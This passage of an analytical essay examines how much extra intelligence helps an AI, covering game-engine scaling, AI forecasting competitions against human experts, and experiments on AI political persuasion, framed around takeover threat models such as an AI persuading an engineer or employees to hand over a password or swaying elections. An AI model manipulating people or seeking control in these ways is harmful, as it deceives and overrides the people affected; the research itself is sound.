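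The board game Hex is PSPACE-complete in general, but the best networks took less than three hours of training on one graphics card to match a program that plays perfectly on the 9 × 9 board. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

Elo ratings in Hex rise with the logarithm of computing, following the curve described earlier. But a gain of 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing also means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as computing to the power 1.25, slightly faster than computing itself. Once play is perfect, more computing improves neither the rating nor the odds.

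Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. Elo ratings can mislead if they depend on an unusual set of opponents, so the researchers also rated their programs using only games that involved players built on an exact solver. Strength grew with network size at almost the same rate under both ratings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that developers can use such curves to predict which network size will play best for a given amount of computation.

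Jones also found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search during play. A network that has learned to recognise good positions doesn't need to search as much, and the calculation of search depth above leaves this out.

Chess programmers used to estimate that each doubling of speed added about 70 Elo points. At that rate, a program running a thousand times faster would gain about 700 points and have an expected score of 98% against the slower version, even though it would search fewer than four half-moves deeper.

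The strongest programs now gain much less from extra computing. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a match between two copies of the program Stockfish, one with 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other with 45. The copy with more time was only 14 rating points stronger. With 100 games, the margin of error is a few dozen points either way, so the true gain could be zero, but it is probably well below 70. Extra computing helped far more when both sides had very little. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass says, without giving data, that today's top programs gain almost nothing, and suggests that they might gain more if chess had no draws. This is plausible, because two players who make very few mistakes will draw most of their games, however much more computing one of them has.

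In chess, returns to computing evidently became small only after machines had a large lead over people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached. Branwen puts the best program of 2016 at 3358, which implies an expected score of about 94% against that person. This estimate is rough because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. The machines' lead came from better algorithms as well as faster hardware. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, better algorithms account for about half of Stockfish's improvement in fast games over eight years.

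Hex and chess are unusually favourable to machines. The rules never change, there are no dice or hidden cards, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. How much extra intelligence helps in these games is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help in business or war. But the games do show that even when a game is intractable in general, it can be possible to play much better than the best human.

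### Processes with no shortcut

Some processes may have no shortcut. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome with much less work than carrying out every step. One of his main examples, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white ones. At each step, every cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The starting state is known exactly, so the prediction can't be spoiled by small measurement errors that grow over time. Yet nobody has found a way to work out the central cell's colour after a billion steps without doing most of the work of computing the earlier steps.

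Irreducibility would limit foresight even with perfect measurements, but it is hard to show that it limits any particular plan. Nobody has proved that an economy is irreducible, or even that Rule 30 is. A computer can also simulate the steps of an irreducible process faster than they happen, and so still get the answer early. And some features of such a process may be easy to predict. For example, about half of the central cells computed so far in Rule 30 are black.

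How much limited computing power holds back an AI in a given contest depends on whether it needs the best possible plan or only a better plan than its opponent's. If a better plan is enough, the useful evidence is how much extra computing has improved results on similar tasks, especially above the human level. The most common mistake is to treat a theorem about solving every case of a problem exactly as a limit on how well an agent can do in the cases it meets.

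## Forecasting elections, wars and other social events

Elections and wars have no known equivalent to the fixed rules of chess or the equations that govern the atmosphere, and the people involved can read a forecast and change what they do.

### Why societies may resist prediction

A forecast can change the event it predicts. If a newspaper reports that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If polls put a candidate far ahead, some of her supporters may not bother to vote.

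Accurate public forecasts are still possible in principle. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how voters react to a forecast can allow for the reaction. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but she loses a quarter of a point for each point the published forecast is above 50%. Publishing 55% would then produce a result of 53.75%, but publishing 54% would produce exactly 54%. Simon's proof requires only that the vote changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. In practice, it is hard to know how voters will react, a problem forecasters can avoid by keeping the forecast secret.

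Markets are hard to predict because trading on a pattern tends to remove it. If traders noticed that a share rose every Monday, they would buy it on Friday, pushing up Friday's price until the Monday rise disappeared. The remaining price changes depend mostly on news that nobody has yet. This limits the average trader more than the best one, since whoever spots a pattern first can profit until the others catch up.

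The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can scientifically predict future discoveries, because anyone who knew the content of a discovery would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. In 1900, for example, no one could have forecast the politics of nuclear weapons, because no one knew about nuclear fission. He applied the argument to machines too, claiming that no calculating machine could predict its own future results.

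He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under specified conditions, and his argument is much stronger for forecasts fifty years ahead than for forecasts three months before an election. It also does not fully apply to a very advanced AI. An AI ahead of human science might already know some of what people will later discover, even if it cannot know its own future discoveries.

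### Two experiments on predictability

In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well researchers could predict people's lives. The data came from a long-running study of 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, and included nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss by the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training.

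The organisers gave 160 teams the outcomes for half of the families and tested their predictions on families whose outcomes the organisers had withheld. A score of 0 meant no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whichever method they used.

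Better methods therefore improved predictions very little with these data. The outcomes might still be predictable with more or better data, because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and the surveys may have left out things that mattered, such as a helpful teacher or an illness.

In 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which they replayed the same social event several times. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

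All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar listeners, but different songs became hits in different worlds. One song ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but finished first in one world and 40th in another. Quality had some effect: the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the researchers strengthened social influence by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and less predictable.

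An expert who knew exactly how good each song was could not have predicted the hits in advance. The experiment is weaker evidence that someone watching the download counts would also have failed, because early downloads were visible to everybody and influenced later ones. How predictable a social event is depends heavily on when the forecaster has to make the forecast.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

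Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event will make errors. Researchers often measure these errors with the Brier score, the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the expected score is

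0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

No other answer has a lower expected score, so 0.16 is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49, or 0.17. In general, someone who says *q* about an event with probability *p* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and a better forecaster can reduce only the second.

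Because the second term is often small, it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a perfect one. If 50 unrelated questions each have a true probability of 0.8, a forecaster who always says 0.7 will beat one who always says 0.8 about 19% of the time by luck. It would take about 250 such questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error.

The true probability also depends on what information is available. The result of an election may be uncertain to everyone a week beforehand, but an official who has counted the ballots afterwards knows it. Better polls can therefore lower the irreducible error, which more thought about the old polls cannot do.

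### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to that minimum. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

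Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why they don't expect machines to gain the decisive advantage in forecasting that speed gives them in chess. They think the computation needed for a forecast is fairly simple, so a trained team with ordinary software can extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for low Brier scores, so it would be odd if they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they count training and tools as part of human ability, which improves as these do, and that they were not talking about biological limits.

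That answers the objection about evolution but makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team can use advanced AI, any improvement in AI helps both sides, so AI working alone may never pull ahead. The fairest test would match AI alone against a trained team with only simple tools, on geopolitical questions, with prior agreement on how large a lead counts as meaningful. Nobody has run that test, but several competitions come close.

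### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots compete against professional forecasters it chose for their past accuracy. The bots use AI language models to research questions and give probabilities. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and those of about ten professionals into another.

Metaculus scores the bot team on each question by comparing the probability it gave the actual outcome, *b*, with the probability the professional team gave it, *h*. The score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), so zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

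| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

Metaculus reported at the time that the professionals clearly beat the bots in the second quarter of 2025. The bots' score of −20.03 means that they typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%, and the professionals' lead over 99 questions was small enough that it could be luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap, with a p-value of 0.935. The table's interval for that season is an estimate based on the p-value.

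These results don't prove that the bots forecast as well as the professionals. The spring interval allows for the professionals leading by nearly five points. The professionals also did better as individuals, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring, although only four did in summer.

The conditions differed in ways that could have helped either side. According to Metaculus, the professionals had three days per question in spring and could discuss it together. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so they may have seen slightly newer information. Many questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver or what petrol would cost in April, had little to do with geopolitics. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, although the samples were small.

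Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far in these tournaments, because the bots have caught up with human forecasters without overtaking them. But the bots caught up within about a year, and we would also see a tie at this point if they were going to overtake the humans.

### ForecastBench and the frozen baseline

A superforecaster is a person with a tested record of forecasting far more accurately than most others. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a result at least this favourable to one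 side would have occurred by chance about 41% of the time.

Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices. The others come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The Institute considers these a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions too.

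*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes what this means. It points out that the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, whereas the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare performance on different questions, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better than individuals.

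Good Judgment's earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, relays another worry, that an AI system may eventually pass the human score by chance because developers enter so many.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, even though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question. But Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large leads in the Metaculus tournaments, and the 2026 results have since removed most of that support. The Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should replace the old baseline but may not address the lack of teamwork.

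Another criticism is that AI systems may simply copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, compared the accuracy of 527 entries with the market's. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

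Dominus also looked at the Institute's own test models, which answered the same questions with and without seeing the price. Without it they scored 51.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With it they scored 68.1, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. These basic models lacked the research tools that the leading systems use, so the best systems may depend on the price much less. The human forecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

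The market price is therefore a hard baseline to beat, and it already reflects most of what either side knows about these questions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that little accuracy is left to gain, but the same result would appear if everyone started from the market price and barely adjusted it.

### The Metaculus Cup and the role of luck

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

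The cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck plays a large part. In the calculation above, a forecaster who was ten percentage points off on each of 50 questions still beat a perfect one about a fifth of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. Halfway through the summer cup, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten.

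The entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, calls such tournaments "exhibition results". One AI victory would mean little on its own, but it carries more weight because Metaculus's separate contest with professionals also showed almost no gap.

### Profits on prediction markets

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another start-up, FutureSearch, made a more ordinary 6% between June and September on a portfolio of $100,000.

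Summer's result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical of what such systems earn. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. A bettor can double $35 many times without affecting prices, but someone with $2 million soon runs out of people willing to bet against them at good odds.

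Much of the profit probably comes from speed. A skilled person might need hours to find one mispriced bet and then be able to stake only a few thousand dollars on it, while an AI can check hundreds of markets a week. *Telling the Future* argues that AI's main advantage in accuracy is also the amount of research it can do. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If this explanation is right, the recent gains come partly from speed and effort, and that part doesn't count as a return to intelligence under a definition that holds speed and effort fixed.

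### Why parity leaves the headroom open

If the best people and the best machines are now about equally accurate, both may be close to the highest accuracy possible or far below it. Researchers observe only the total error, so they cannot tell from a shared Brier score of 0.17 whether 0.16 of it is irreducible and 0.01 avoidable, or 0.05 is irreducible and 0.12 avoidable.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events will happen. Someone who says "30%" about every question is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happen.

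The Metaculus results suggest that forecasts could still improve somewhat. If both teams had known the true probabilities given the same information, they would have made identical forecasts and scored zero on every question. The width of the spring interval implies that a question's score was typically about 18 points from zero, so on many questions at least one team's forecast was noticeably worse than the best possible one.

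Averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score that is lower than the average of their separate scores by exactly the square of half the difference between the forecasts. If the forecasts differ by 0.1, averaging improves the score by only 0.0025. Their disagreement therefore indicates little room for greater accuracy, but it doesn't show errors that both forecasters make.

*Telling the Future* lists flaws in AI forecasting that developers could probably fix, such as trouble reading some web pages, and harder ones, such as overconfidence. Having such flaws left to fix makes it more likely that AI forecasts will keep improving. Astral Codex Ten proposes watching whether accuracy levels off near the human level or keeps rising, and expects a decisive answer within two years. Chess programs kept improving long after they had passed the best players. Forecasting may turn out differently, but the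 current tie between AI and human forecasters is poor evidence either way.

### How much time skill buys

A small difference in Brier score can be hard to interpret, so it helps to compare how far ahead forecasters can predict events with the same reliability. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) compared superforecasters with regular participants in a large forecasting tournament. The superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular participants could 60 days ahead.

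A gain of 240 days is enormous by the standards of weather forecasting. If errors doubled every three days, forecasting that much further ahead would require measurements about 10²⁴ times more precise. The regular forecasters were therefore missing things at 60 days that other people could already work out, and their difficulty cannot have come mainly from chaos of this kind.

Besides individual ability, the superforecasters had the advantages of working in teams with one another and putting in a great deal of effort. The comparison also covers only the gap between ordinary and excellent people. A machine might extend the warning time another fivefold beyond the superforecasters', or hardly at all. But five times the warning could matter a great deal to a government preparing for a war, even if its forecasts improved only modestly on average.

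### Long-range, conditional and causal questions

Most of the evidence so far concerns events a few months away. Nobody has had a competent AI forecaster for long enough to check its predictions several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting that far ahead, but the Hindustan Times notes that nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of forecasts over 25 years, which tested only people.

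On a conditional question, a forecaster estimates how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year before its parity announcement and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the systems had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The experts expected results from a new experiment within a few months.

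An agent choosing between plans usually needs to answer a causal question, which is even harder. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The challenger wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 20% if it is strong. Whoever wins, a recession follows 60% of the time if the economy was weak and 10% if it was strong. A correct conditional forecast then gives a 50% chance of recession if the challenger wins and 20% if the incumbent wins. Yet who wins has no effect on the chance of recession, so rigging the election for the incumbent would not reduce it.

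An AI could try to correct for this by making separate forecasts for each state of the economy and many other background conditions at once. These forecasts would be hard to check because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Good results there would be encouraging, but a game has fixed rules and far fewer kinds of surprise than a real society.

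Skilled forecasters, both people and AI systems, have repeatedly underestimated the progress of AI. In one failure listed by Astral Codex Ten, they gave only a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. Since different AI abilities tend to improve together, these errors may be one large mistake rather than many separate ones. They may also mean that historical rates are a poor guide when the thing being forecast is changing unusually fast. Popper would have expected this difficulty, because the forecasts depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

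An analyst can judge how much the unpredictability of societies would limit an AI by listing the events its plan depends on and how far ahead it must know each one. The analyst can then compare the best forecasts at that range with a simple baseline, such as the market price or how often similar events have happened before. If the plan depends on what the AI's own actions would cause, success on ordinary forecasting questions is only weak evidence that the plan will work. The most common mistake is to assume that no one could know more than the best human forecasters do.

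## Predicting and persuading individual people

An election forecaster can ignore most differences between voters, but someone who wants a particular engineer to hand over a password has to consider how that engineer differs from other people. Some accounts of superintelligence suppose that it could find the right words by simulating the person it is talking to.

### Simulating the listener

An AI with an exact simulation of someone's brain could test thousands of sentences on it and then use the best one on the real person. Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, argue that chaos would defeat this method. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and small errors in predicting them typically multiply by about 2.7 in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon behave differently from the original.

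They say such a copy would stay accurate for at most a second. The horizon formula gives a somewhat longer limit, because a very precise copy starts with a very small error. If errors multiply by 2.7 every half-second, a copy accurate to one part in a million would lose all resemblance to the original after about seven seconds, and one accurate to one part in a trillion after about fourteen. Both times are much too short to rehearse a conversation.

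Some steps of the argument have much better support than others:

| Step | Support from Heninger and Johnson |
|---|---|
| Neurons and small networks can be chaotic | Experimental evidence |
| Chaos carries tiny uncertainties all the way up to behaviour | Hard to show, but "likely" for some part of the brain in some circumstances |
| Nobody can simulate a person's exact behaviour | Follows only for behaviour that depends on such chaos |
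| A simulation might predict people no better than good rules of thumb | An analogy with weather forecasting |
| The ceiling on manipulating people is fairly low | "Plausible", but they had not tested it |

Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* also reports that the strongest evidence of chaos comes from single cells. The giant nerve fibre of the squid, for example, fires unpredictably at certain concentrations of sodium. Electrical recordings of the whole brain look irregular too, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or random noise. A scientist quoted by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, says that chaos in the brain "is still a debate".

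A companion page from AI Impacts adds that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. To steer a chaotic system, the controller has to send it the right kind of signal faster than the errors grow. Conversation is probably too slow for that.

### Tendencies that hold across people

The main reply to Heninger and Johnson is that a persuader doesn't need to know exactly what a listener will do. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till can't predict which child will ask for them, but it sells more sweets. Chaos can leave such tendencies intact, just as July is warmer than January even though weather is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson accept that some human behaviour is clearly predictable. They add that the statistics of a brain might also shift chaotically, but they don't claim this strongly.

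Brain recordings give the reply some support. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside twenty people's brains. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted their behaviour, with bursts of chaotic activity when the behaviour changed.

Experiments also suggest that detailed knowledge of the listener doesn't make persuasion much more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave the AI model GPT-4 personal data about each reader and found that its tailored political messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result. None of these systems had anything like a simulation of the reader,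 so nobody knows how much one would help, but AI evidently persuades people without it.

### What the sceptics predict

Someone who rejects the argument from chaos can still doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. Barak and Edelman say that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. Their example fits requests that the listener strongly opposes, but it fits persuasion in general less well, because a dog can't follow an argument and a clever owner will offer it meat in exchange for the bone.

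In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the more precise prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think human performance at this, as at forecasting, is already close to the limit set by irreducible error.

They stress self-interest because many tests of AI persuasion ask listeners to give up little or nothing. In one study they criticise, some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. They admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, for instance about how much to allow for human persuaders' limited patience.

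### Larger models and longer conversations

Most of the large experiments come from a group around Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested messages of 150 to 250 words on 25,982 American adults. Some read a message by one of 24 AI models, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by about 5.8 percentage points. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with 30 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

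The larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and kept to the topic, which the best models already did perfectly. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues put the ceiling on the persuasive effect of such messages at about 12 points, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

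Conversation left more room for improvement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. Yet two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had further trained them in different ways. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

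Models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to argue with facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Personalisation added only 0.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Around 30% of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate. The earlier study's finding that larger models were barely more persuasive was therefore a poor guide to how persuasive AI could become by other means.

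### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who had a strong incentive to win. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 text conversations. They talked to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell the listeners whether their partner was human.

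The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose which policy positions everyone would argue for and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on listeners' opinions (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
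|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses only the AI's conversations from the coaching experiment, where it did slightly better than its overall average. In that experiment, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and looking at what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

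The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write replies of similar length and at a similar speed to the debaters'. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims had larger effects, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

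The AI's lead therefore came mainly from speed, and the experiment provides little evidence that extra intelligence helps when speed is held fixed. The lead still gives AI more influence in practice, because AIs in real use are not made to type slowly. The lead may be smaller in other conditions, such as when people talk face to face or already trust the human persuader.

### Opinions, actions and self-interest

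Most of the effect on opinions faded, and the AI gained no lasting control over the listeners. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of them again, typically about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The last of the four experiments measured behaviour by letting listeners give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

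*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The AI models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause. These results don't show that an AI can get people to act against their own interests.

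The trial closest to that question is *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), in which 233 participants made financial and emotional decisions while talking to an AI. Those who talked to a manipulative AI shifted towards harmful options significantly more than those who talked to a neutral one. But the decisions were hypothetical, and no trained person attempted the same manipulation, so the trial does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison.

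*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That goes too far for persuasion, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed the human team simple automated tools, whereas the 2026 experiments disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not insert prepared text.

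However, their reason for the prediction looks weaker. They thought that trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, but in text conversations about policy, the elite debaters fell at least four points short of AI. Trained people might still be near the limit when agreeing would harm the listener, but that now needs separate evidence. A fair test would have AI and trained persuaders, with their tools, try to talk people into accepting the smaller of two real payments for no good cause.

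### Millions of conversations

A small effect on each person can matter if an AI talks to enough people. Suppose a million voters each have one conversation, and the 1.9 points that remain months later carry over fully into votes. The campaign would gain about 19,000 votes, which could decide a close election. This estimate is generous because people who change their opinion on a policy often still vote the same way.

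A human campaign could also hold a million conversations. At 14 minutes each, the typical length in the policy experiments, they would take about 233,000 hours, which fewer than 120 full-time canvassers could work in a year if they never had to wait for the next listener. Listeners are much harder to find, and the researchers had to pay theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. They add that identity checks on online platforms may keep AI from reaching some of its targets. So far, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

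Rival messages could cancel much of the gain. Suppose another campaign's AI talks to the same million voters and moves them 1.5 points the other way. If the two effects add up, the first campaign's gain falls from 19,000 votes to 4,000. That they add up is an assumption, because none of these experiments had two persuaders compete for the same listener. If it is roughly right, a campaign gains only to the extent that its AI is more persuasive than its rival's, and two campaigns with the same AI gain nothing on each other. The company that supplies the AI could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

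Reach helps most when an AI needs to persuade only one person out of many. If each of 300 employees has an independent 1% chance of giving away a password, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will. The AI doesn't need to predict which one. In practice the chances aren't independent, since the first employee to notice the trick can warn the others.

How much an AI would gain from persuasion depends on whether it needs to persuade one particular person or anyone in a large group, what they would lose by agreeing, how long they must stay persuaded, and who is arguing against the AI. The most common mistake is to treat a change of opinion after one conversation as lasting control over a person.

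## Strategy over years in companies and governments

Leaders of companies and countries must anticipate markets, rivals and voters at the same time, and often wait years to learn whether a decision was right. In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt it will gain a similar lead in long-term strategy, and therefore doubt it could take control from people who have AI tools of their own.

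### Why skill may matter most at middle distances

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, because somebody can soon judge the result on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence before carrying it out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, and might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

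They claim that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one looks. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are neither so easy that a rule of thumb can answer them nor so hard that nobody can.

An invented example shows why the advantage peaks in the middle. Suppose an ordinary planner's forecast starts with an error of 1% and a brilliant planner's starts with 0.1%. Both errors double every month until they reach 100%, where a forecast is no better than a simple baseline.

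| Months ahead | Ordinary planner's error | Brilliant planner's error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.8% | 7.2 |
| 7 | 100% | 12.8% | 87.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 51.2% | 48.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The brilliant planner has a huge advantage at seven months but none at ten. Barak and Edelman think real economies and societies behave roughly like this, though they don't claim they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

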